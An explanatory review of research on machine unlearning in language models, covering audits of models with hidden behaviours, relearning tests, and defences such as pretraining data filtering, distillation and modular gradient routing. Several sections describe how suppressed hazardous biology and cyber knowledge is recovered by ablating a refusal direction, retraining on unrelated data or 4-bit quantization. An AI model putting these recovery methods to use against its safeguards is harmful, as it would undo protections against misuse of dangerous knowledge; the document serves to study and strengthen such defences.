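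Reading a model's neurons may also help when a tester doesn't know what content the model avoids. Shone and Dunlap had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 58 models with hidden behaviours, three times each. Some of the models hinted at a secret word but never said it. According to 新智元, the auditor identified the hidden behaviour in 40% of audits when it could see only the models' output. It succeeded in 61% with a tool that exaggerated the main effect of fine-tuning, and in 75% when it also had information about the neurons.

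These figures cover many kinds of hidden behaviour, so they do not show how often the auditor found a secret word. The same AI model also graded the audits, using descriptions of the training. Still, the gain from 61% to 75% suggests that neurons contain evidence an auditor would miss by studying only the models' responses.

### Whether the knowledge is behind a refusal

If avoidance training teaches a model to refuse, removing the refusal might bring the content back. Earlier work found that one direction in a model's activations controls much of its refusal behaviour. A small course project, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, tested whether the same direction accounts for unlearning. It used six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each trained with a different method to avoid the biology knowledge covered by the WMDP benchmark.

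The test requires a direction that controls refusal, and the author found a clear one in only one version. That version combined RMU with ILU, which is meant to make unlearning last through later fine-tuning. Removing the direction cut the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but its accuracy on the biology questions did not improve. The 95% confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. Refusal therefore did not keep this model from answering the biology questions.

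The test was inconclusive for the other five versions. In the plain RMU version, removing the direction only partly reduced refusal. Three versions produced text too broken for their refusals to be informative. The fifth, trained with IDK+AP to say "I don't know" about the forget set, no longer refused any harmful requests, although the original model refused 98% of them. Training a model to decline one kind of question can evidently make it less likely to refuse other kinds of request.

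The author then removed a different direction, the one in which unlearning had shifted the model's activations on text from the forget set. In a separate experiment, the author trained each version on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions, where the original model scored 73.2%, and on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. The starting scores come from the mathematics experiment and differ by at most 0.3 points from those in the other experiment.

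| Method | Biology: after unlearning | Biology: shifted direction removed | Biology: after mathematics training | MMLU: before and after mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 53.9% | 69.5% | 62.5% → 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% | 57.9% | 57.8% | 65.3% → 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 56.4% | 49.3% | 54.6% → 52.8% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | No confirmed gain | 44.3% | 54.7% → 57.1% |
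| IDK+AP | 35.2% | 42.1% | 40.4% | 47.3% → 41.1% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 26.4% | No confirmed gain | 54.1% | 24.9% → 54.7% |

Training the RMU version on school mathematics, which contains no virology, restored about 92% of the lost accuracy. That model's MMLU score fell slightly, so a general improvement can't explain the result. But the MMLU score of the version trained with gradient ascent rose about 30 points from chance level. Mathematics training may have repaired that model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions of any kind, though it could not have taught it the biology.

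The models often explained their answers poorly. In a small sample of questions where removing the shifted direction had corrected the answer, the explanation supported the correct choice in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for RMU with ILU. But the figures were only 63% and 60% for questions the models had answered correctly all along, so some of the poor explanations came from the models' general state.

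The NPO version probably still had the information in its weights, although it wrote incoherent text whatever the input. With one direction removed, it scored 56.4% on four-choice questions. That is far above chance, and removing a direction can't teach a model which answers are right. The author is reluctant to call the higher score genuine recovery, which is reasonable if recovery means giving answers someone could use.

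### What separates relearning from new learning

Retraining is a more general test because the tester doesn't have to know where the block is. However, it can also teach the model the content being tested for. If a tester trains a model on the sentence "Marta Oskeld's locker code is 4719" and the model then gives the code, it may have just learned it. Learning the code faster than a model never trained on it would be evidence that some trace remained, but some unlearning methods are designed to slow later training, which makes speed hard to interpret.

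A better test is to retrain the model on other people's locker codes and then ask for Oskeld's. If the codes are independent, the training data contain no information about 4719. Deeb and Roger's relearning test uses this principle. Their datasets included the years of twentieth-century events, questions from academic subjects and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions.

To distinguish relearning from new learning, researchers can give the same retraining to a model that was never trained on the facts. When Deeb and Roger did this with invented birth years, that model stayed near chance. They had no such model for real facts learned in pretraining, so they chose facts that are practically impossible to infer from one another.

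They also retrained the original model, which separates lost knowledge from practice with the test format. They carried out unlearning on plain statements but used multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing. Both models therefore got the same practice with such questions. The main score is the ratio

U / O

where U is the unlearned model's accuracy on the tested facts after retraining and O is the original's. They call this the recovery rate, though it differs from the share of prompts that reveal the content. For knowledge from pretraining, it was at least 88%.

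The ratio does not correct for guessing. Suppose the original scores 60% after retraining, the unlearned model 53% and a never-trained model 25%. The ratio is 88%, but with the correction for guessing applied earlier to Gupta and colleagues' recovery rates, the share of knowledge that remains is

(53 − 25) / (60 − 25) = 80%

A model that had lost everything would still have a ratio of 42% in this example, so the correction matters more for low ratios. Two methods had ratios below 35% on the invented birth years. If the original model scored close to 100% there, guessing alone would give a ratio of about 25%, so those methods may have removed most of what fine-tuning had taught.

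Stronger unlearning did not fully remove pretrained knowledge. Deeb and Roger strengthened the unlearning method RMU until the model's accuracy on questions it was meant to still answer fell to 25%. Retraining still restored much of its accuracy on the years of historical events. A model can thus lose the ability to answer almost any question while the facts targeted for removal remain in its weights.

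The researchers also checked the test on a model they had built to hide facts. They first taught it invented birth years by training only the first half of its layers. They then froze those layers, so the stored facts could not change, and trained the second half to suppress some of the birth years while still answering questions about others. Accuracy on the suppressed birth years was 35% before retraining and 83% afterwards, close to the 82% for the retained ones.

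This result is useful because the model had to suppress the birth years of particular people instead of refusing all such questions. But the suppression was artificial, and retraining might still fail to recover facts if each were blocked separately in a different part of the network. The method also works poorly for skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent parts because practice with one part helps with the rest.

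Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found that training on even loosely related text could bring back what models seemed to have forgotten. Public medical articles revived hazardous biology knowledge, and general information about Harry Potter revived passages from the books. The recited passages are more convincing evidence, because a general description doesn't contain the books' exact words, whereas medical articles might teach some of the biology in the test. Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that similar sentence structure may matter more than a shared subject.

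*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2026) combined relearning with measurements of how far unlearning had moved a model's internal representations. It distinguished unlearning that brief fine-tuning can reverse from unlearning that lasts, and considered whether the model's other abilities survive. The study found it very difficult to achieve forgetting that was both lasting and limited to its target, though it identified one apparent case. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites seven earlier studies for the view that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning.

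These results mostly concern methods that make small changes after pretraining and try to keep the rest of the model intact, so they do not prove that a language model can never lose a fact. Such a method next needs to pass a relearning test with the right controls.

### What happens when a developer compresses the model

Avoided content can return without any further training. Developers often compress a finished model by quantization, which saves memory by storing the model's weights with less precision. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values within its group, so the software rounds each original weight to one of them.

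*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) measured how much targeted knowledge unlearned models retain before and after compression, which rounds their weights to lower precision. With unlearning methods designed to preserve other abilities, the models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit compression. Compression to 8 bits had much less effect. Rounding uses no information about the forget set, so it can't have supplied the missing content.

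The study's explanation is that unlearning often changes weights so little that rounding during compression erases the change. Suppose the permitted values are 0.01 apart and training moves a weight from 0.0320 to 0.0322. Both round to 0.03, so the compressed model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. Methods with a retain term tend to make small changes because they are designed to keep the model close to its starting point.

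Rounding does not erase every small change. If weights are spread evenly between the permitted values, a change of 0.0002 will move about one in 50 of them across a rounding boundary. Each of those weights then changes by 0.01, which is 50 times as much, so the average change stays the same. But the model loses the precise pattern of many small adjustments. This loss may break a finely balanced block while leaving more robust knowledge usable.

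A developer who measures avoidance at full precision and then releases a 4-bit version has not tested the weights that people will use. The 4-bit model needs the same comparison with 4-bit versions of the original and never-trained models, because rounding can also change how often those models guess correctly.

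## Training that makes avoidance carry over or keeps the content out

A model trained to avoid certain content can still produce it after someone rewords a question, retrains the model or compresses it. Developers can train a finished model to avoid the content across more prompts, which takes little compute. They can also keep the content out of the weights that people will use. This usually requires controlling pretraining or doing a second long training run, but attackers can then recover much less of the content through new prompts or retraining.

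### Varying the wording of the forget set

Gradient ascent on TOFU's repetitive questions suppressed the answers' template more than the authors' names. To correct this, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o write several versions of each question with the same meaning but a different structure. For example, "What is Marta Oskeld's locker code?" might become "Which four digits open the locker that belongs to Marta Oskeld?" The researchers kept the versions that looked least like the originals, then applied the same unlearning method to the new forget set.

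They measured the similarity of two strings as

S = 1 − d / (length of the longer string)

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into the other. "Locker" and "docket" differ in two of six letters, so S is 0.67. Rewriting lowered the average similarity between the forget set and full-name questions about other authors from 0.45 to 0.22.

Retraining on those full-name questions had earlier brought back most of the suppressed names, but it brought back none after 50 steps of unlearning on the varied forget set. However, the retraining questions still used the old template, which was now less common in the forget set. Retraining on questions as varied as the new forget set would be a harder test.

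Varied wording also reduced the damage to other knowledge, because the model needed fewer steps to stop giving the names. Word overlap with the correct answers about retained authors was 0.41, compared with 0.10 after unlearning on the original questions. But a model that has never seen TOFU's authors can score almost as well, so the unlearned model had apparently still lost most of what it was supposed to keep.

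### Redirecting a name

Paraphrases can't cover every form a question might take, such as a multiple-choice question that the model answers with a letter. Ye and colleagues therefore change how the model represents the person's name, which most questions about that person contain. Their method, Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), edits a matrix W in one layer. The columns of W are the fixed vectors that the layer's neurons add to the residual stream. To make the model treat Stephen King as Donald Trump, the method has three steps:

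1. Run the model on five sentences that mention King, and average the neurons' activations at the last token of the name. Call this average k.
2. Find the average residual stream at King's name and at Trump's. Call the difference R.
3. Change W so that the layer adds R when its activations match k, but behaves as before on ordinary text.

The formula for the change simplifies to

ΔW = R kᵀP / (1 + kᵀPk)

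The matrix P removes from a vector every direction that the neurons' activations use on a large sample of Wikipedia text. When the layer's activations are x, its output changes by R × kᵀPx / (1 + kᵀPk). If x equals k and kᵀPk is 9, the output moves 90% of the way from King to Trump. If x uses only directions found in the Wikipedia sample, Px is zero and the output stays the same. Calculating P takes a while, but a developer does it only once per model, and each edit then takes seconds.

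In Llama-3-8B, ROCR lowered the probability of correct answers to fill-in-the-blank questions by 60% and of spelled-out answers by 29%. Both drops were larger than those from any of the four methods compared earlier. Multiple-choice accuracy fell 38% of the way to chance, compared with 31% for gradient ascent, so ROCR's effect still depended on the question format. Its clearer advantage was selectivity, since no score on retained facts fell by more than 8%, whereas refusal training had cut one by almost half and made the model refuse some harmless questions.

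ROCR changes only one matrix, so facts about King stored elsewhere in the network remain. The edit also depends on the activations that King's name produces. A question that describes King and asks for the name might not trigger it, for the same reason that models often fail to reverse a fact. A user who asks when King was born may get Trump's birth year in a fluent answer with no sign that anything is missing. That would be a false statement about a real person, although Ye and colleagues count natural answers as an advantage.

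### Removing what a fact shares with other facts

Unlearning one fact can weaken many others. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) calculated the weight update that would make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is". That update would also weaken "Madrid" as the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. Most of the model's activity at that point in the sentence concerns capitals and sentence structure in general. If unlearning damages these shared parts, retraining on other facts can repair them and bring the suppressed fact back.

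CIR removes the shared parts before it changes any weights. For one token, the usual update to a weight matrix is proportional to g aᵀ, where a is the activation that enters the matrix and g is the gradient that arrives at its output. CIR first removes from a the part that points along the average activation, which leaves a′. It then calculates

a_pure = a′ − Σᵢ (a′ · pᵢ)pᵢ

The vectors pᵢ are principal components, the directions in which activations on the forget set vary most. Sondej and Yang removed 24 of them from the activations. They treated the gradients the same way, removing 36 components. The product of the remaining activations and gradients should mostly affect the target fact.

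They also changed the loss. Lowering the logit of the right answer stopped the model from recalling it, but the model could still recognise it in a multiple-choice question. Their final loss acts on m, the vector that a layer's neurons add to the residual stream:

L = max(0, m · m₀) / s²

Here m₀ is the same vector before unlearning and s is its average length. The loss reaches zero when m no longer points even partly in its original direction. With this loss, the model did worse at both recall and recognition.

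Sondej and Yang applied CIR to Llama-3.1-8B, using three short sentences for each of a selection of hazardous facts from WMDP. They stopped applying it when the model's loss on ordinary Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. The best competing method was Circuit Breakers, which pushes the residual stream away from its original direction on harmful text, and which they allowed to raise the Wikipedia loss by 3%. After retraining, CIR still lowered accuracy by 80 times as much as Circuit Breakers did for biology and 30 times as much for cybersecurity.

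These ratios are so high partly because retraining undid almost all of the effect of Circuit Breakers. A fall of 20 percentage points is 80 times a fall of a quarter of a point. CIR without a retain set left some of the knowledge in place, since the retrained models scored 51% on biology and 41% on cybersecurity, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

Another result may explain why so many unlearning methods fail relearning tests. Across 50 unlearning runs, accuracy lost on the targeted content before general performance had worsened by 0.1% usually stayed lost after retraining, but retraining could reverse later losses. Deeb and Roger had allowed the methods they tested to worsen general performance by 5%. If this pattern holds for other models, stronger unlearning is the wrong way to keep content from returning.

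CIR needs less than three seconds of computing per fact on one graphics processor, but someone has to write suitable sentences for every fact, possibly in several languages. The update that weakened "Paris" in English would weaken the same fact 54% as strongly in German, but only 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. That measurement used ordinary unlearning without CIR, but there is no obvious reason for a more selective update to carry over better. Sondej and Yang also don't expect CIR in its present form to remove tendencies such as deceptiveness, because the activity behind a tendency may be common to many texts.

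### Reading a secret without learning to write it

Sensitive text often appears inside text that a model should learn from. A company might want to train an email assistant on its staff's messages without teaching it their phone numbers. Loss masking leaves the sensitive tokens in the training text but gives the model no reason to predict them:

L = −Σᵢ mᵢ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The mask mᵢ is 0 for a sensitive token and 1 for any other. In "Marta's code is 4719, so write it down", masking the code prevents the gradient from directly raising its probability. The code still remains in the context when the model learns to predict "so write it down".

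Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, added an invented signature, including an address and phone number, to 100 Enron emails. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a model with 125 million parameters, on a larger set that included these emails. When they prompted the model with a sign-off and the invented name, it produced the rest of the signature in all 100 samples after ordinary training and in none after loss masking.

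In another experiment, the researchers put a secret three-word phrase in 100 emails and ended each email with the same notice. A model trained with the loss masked on the phrase never wrote it in 100 samples with an empty prompt, while a model trained without masking wrote it in six. But when the prompt contained the phrase, the masked model added the notice 89% of the time, compared with 75% for the other model.

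The masked model had therefore stored something about a phrase that it was never trained to write. A person who tried the right phrase could recognise it from the notice that followed. Someone could find Oskeld's code the same way if the text after it depended on the code, since there are only 10,000 candidates to try. Loss masking seems good at preventing recitation, but it gives less protection against someone who can check guesses. Kosireddy and Lucas tested one small model and left its resistance to probing for later work.

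### Filtering the pretraining data

Removing whole documents prevents both problems, provided the filter finds every document that matters. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to list key terms from papers on hazardous biology, then ran a simple search to flag every document containing at least two of them. The strong filter removed all flagged documents, about 8.4% of the main pretraining data. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but used a classifier to readmit harmless documents in the final 50 billion tokens. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

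The filtered models scored at about chance on fill-in versions of WMDP's biology questions, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers but didn't raise the filtered models' biology scores. The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology text, more than ten times as much as models protected only after pretraining could resist.

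An attack of that size is closer to teaching the model the content than to recovering it, because the attacker already has the missing texts. Its cost depends mainly on how hard those texts are to collect. Creating WMDP and its training material, which are deliberately less dangerous than actual hazardous material, cost more than $200,000.

Filtering depends on labels, and accurate labels are expensive. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier can catch 98% of hazardous documents, but at that setting only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A developer must then discard useful text or let some hazardous text through. Filtering also works better for knowledge than for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text did not consistently resist fine-tuning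 attacks better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that a model can write something toxic without the precise information that a filter can withhold.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Filtering has to happen before training. If a model has already learned the content, the developer can train a new model on the old one's outputs (distillation). *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows why the new model's starting weights matter.

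Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until the difference had almost disappeared. By that measure, the unlearning was nearly perfect. Yet when they fine-tuned the bilingual model on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model did. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. An experiment with arithmetic gave the same pattern.

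This is strong evidence that testing a model's outputs can't establish that content has been removed, even when the test compares every probability with those of a reference model never trained on that content. It also suggests a remedy, which Lee and colleagues call Unlearn-and-Distill. The developer suppresses the content with an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a randomly initialised model to match the suppressed model's probabilities on a large body of unlabelled text. The new model learned the suppressed skills much more slowly than the suppressed model did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

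Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_start = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

N is random weights, α controls how much of the old model remains, and β sets the size of the noise. The weights are unchanged when α = 0 and completely random when α and β are both 1. Higher values of α made the content harder to relearn, but the model then needed more training to repair. At its strongest, the method matched retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computing power, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

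The results were weaker for an existing model, Gemma-2-2B. With α at 0.25, hazardous knowledge from WMDP returned more slowly, but the model's general knowledge score was 4.88% lower. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as was used in the original pretraining.

During distillation, a new model can learn anything that the old model's predictions reveal. Suppose the old model avoids the locker code 4719 when asked for it directly but still predicts it after "Marta walked up to her locker and typed in". If the distillation text includes a similar sentence, the new model will learn the code from that prediction. The new model could also learn an unusually low probability for 4719. Broad avoidance is therefore useful before distillation, even if it would not be safe enough alone.

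### Confining knowledge to weights that a developer can delete

A developer who expects to remove a subject can decide in advance where the model will store it. Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking. In a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. Training then treated three kinds of text differently:

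- On articles labelled as biology, the model used all its weights, but training changed only the reserved ones.
- On a tenth of the other articles, training switched the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.
- On the remaining articles, training proceeded as usual.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. They then had to train the model on 92 million tokens of biology text before it matched one trained on everything, the same amount as for a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles. A model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed only 13 million. The reserved-weights method took about 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

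The main advantage over filtering is that missed labels do less harm. The researchers trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter with the same missing labels would have let all 144 million tokens through. Once the reserved weights specialise in Spanish, even unlabelled Spanish text mainly changes those weights. This probably requires plenty of similar labelled text, so it might not work for a single unlabelled mention of Oskeld's code.

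Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects with a method called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer has a large core group of neurons and a small module for each subject. The combined output is

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢEᵢ(h_in)

where Eᵢ is the core or one of the modules, and mᵢ is 1 if it is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Roland and colleagues used modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. As Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out, four switches give 16 versions of the model from one training run. A vetted virology laboratory could have a version with the virology module on, while the public used one without it.

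GRAM always updates the virology module when training on virology text. It also updates the core with a set probability, which was 0.5 in the main experiment with 800 million parameters. Unlike filtering, GRAM can therefore let the core learn from virology text, so the evidence for separation comes from measurements.

Roland and colleagues report these measurements as a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss. The table shows their results for small models trained on children's stories, where each removable subject was a story topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it processes text from the forget set.

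| Method | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Much of the loss depends on general language skill, and models that never saw the topic scored almost the same, so a ratio of 0.77 doesn't mean that the model kept 77% of what it knew about the topic.

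GRAM's results were also close to those of filtering on the four real subjects, and the gap between retained and removed subjects widened as models grew to 5 billion parameters. When half of the training data was unlabeled, GRAM's ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Small add-on weights, trained for each subject on top of a filtered model, did about as well as GRAM when every label was present, but worse when the researchers switched on several at once.

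The retraining attack on the real subjects used only about half a million tokens per subject, so it was much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text but did not test whether the models could carry out harmful tasks. They also don't know how later chat training would affect the separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production Claude model and is unsure whether it ever will.

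### Penalised examples that contain secrets

In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make a model fail and train it on the failures. Roger notes that they commonly pick the most egregious failures, which may contain leaked passwords or security vulnerabilities. In *LLMs sometimes generate purely negatively reinforced text*, he therefore advises developers to limit sensitive information even in examples that always receive the minimum reward.

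Real failures are useful for training because they show what the model does wrong and in which circumstances. An invented substitute may differ in format or vocabulary, so avoidance learned from it may not carry over to the real case. Leaving out the worst failures would give the model little training on the behavior that most needs correcting.

A developer can usually penalise a model for revealing a password without including the real password in the training data. If each copy of the penalised example contains a different random string in place of the password, the model can still learn not to reveal passwords, but there is no fixed string to store. Masking the password's tokens in the loss is a weaker option because they would still be in the model's input, and the model could store something about them.

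Replacing the secret doesn't work when the secret is itself the behaviour being penalised. In Roger's example of the exploited bug, removing the exploit from the penalised code would leave nothing to penalise. The developer then has to weigh the risk that the penalty teaches the model about the bug against the risk that an unpenalised model keeps exploiting it. The only direct evidence for the first risk is the small effect in Roger's password experiment. For now, the better choice seems to be to penalise the exploit and then test for it on prompts unlike those in training.

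### Content the model can derive or read

Keeping a fact out of the weights doesn't stop a model from working it out. If a filter removes Oskeld's locker code from the training data but leaves her school's phone number and the remark that links it to her locker, the model may still be able to infer the code. If the code is arbitrary and the data contain no such clues, a filter that catches every copy can keep the model's guesses at chance. To keep a model from working out a subject like virology, the developer would have to remove much of ordinary biology too. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that some capabilities may overlap so much with useful ones that no method can separate them cleanly.

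A developer can also penalise an answer regardless of how the model reaches it, as Zhao and colleagues did with algorithms, but this may weaken reasoning the model needs for harmless problems.

A prompt can also give a model information that its weights lack. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who had read the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect the same of models trained with selective gradient masking. This matters for any model that can search the web, because it may find the missing information with a single search.

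Suppression helps here because it can be triggered by a text's subject, regardless of where the information came from. When O'Brien and colleagues added Circuit Breakers to a filtered model, it resisted answering the questions correctly even with the abstract in the prompt. But none of their models withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.
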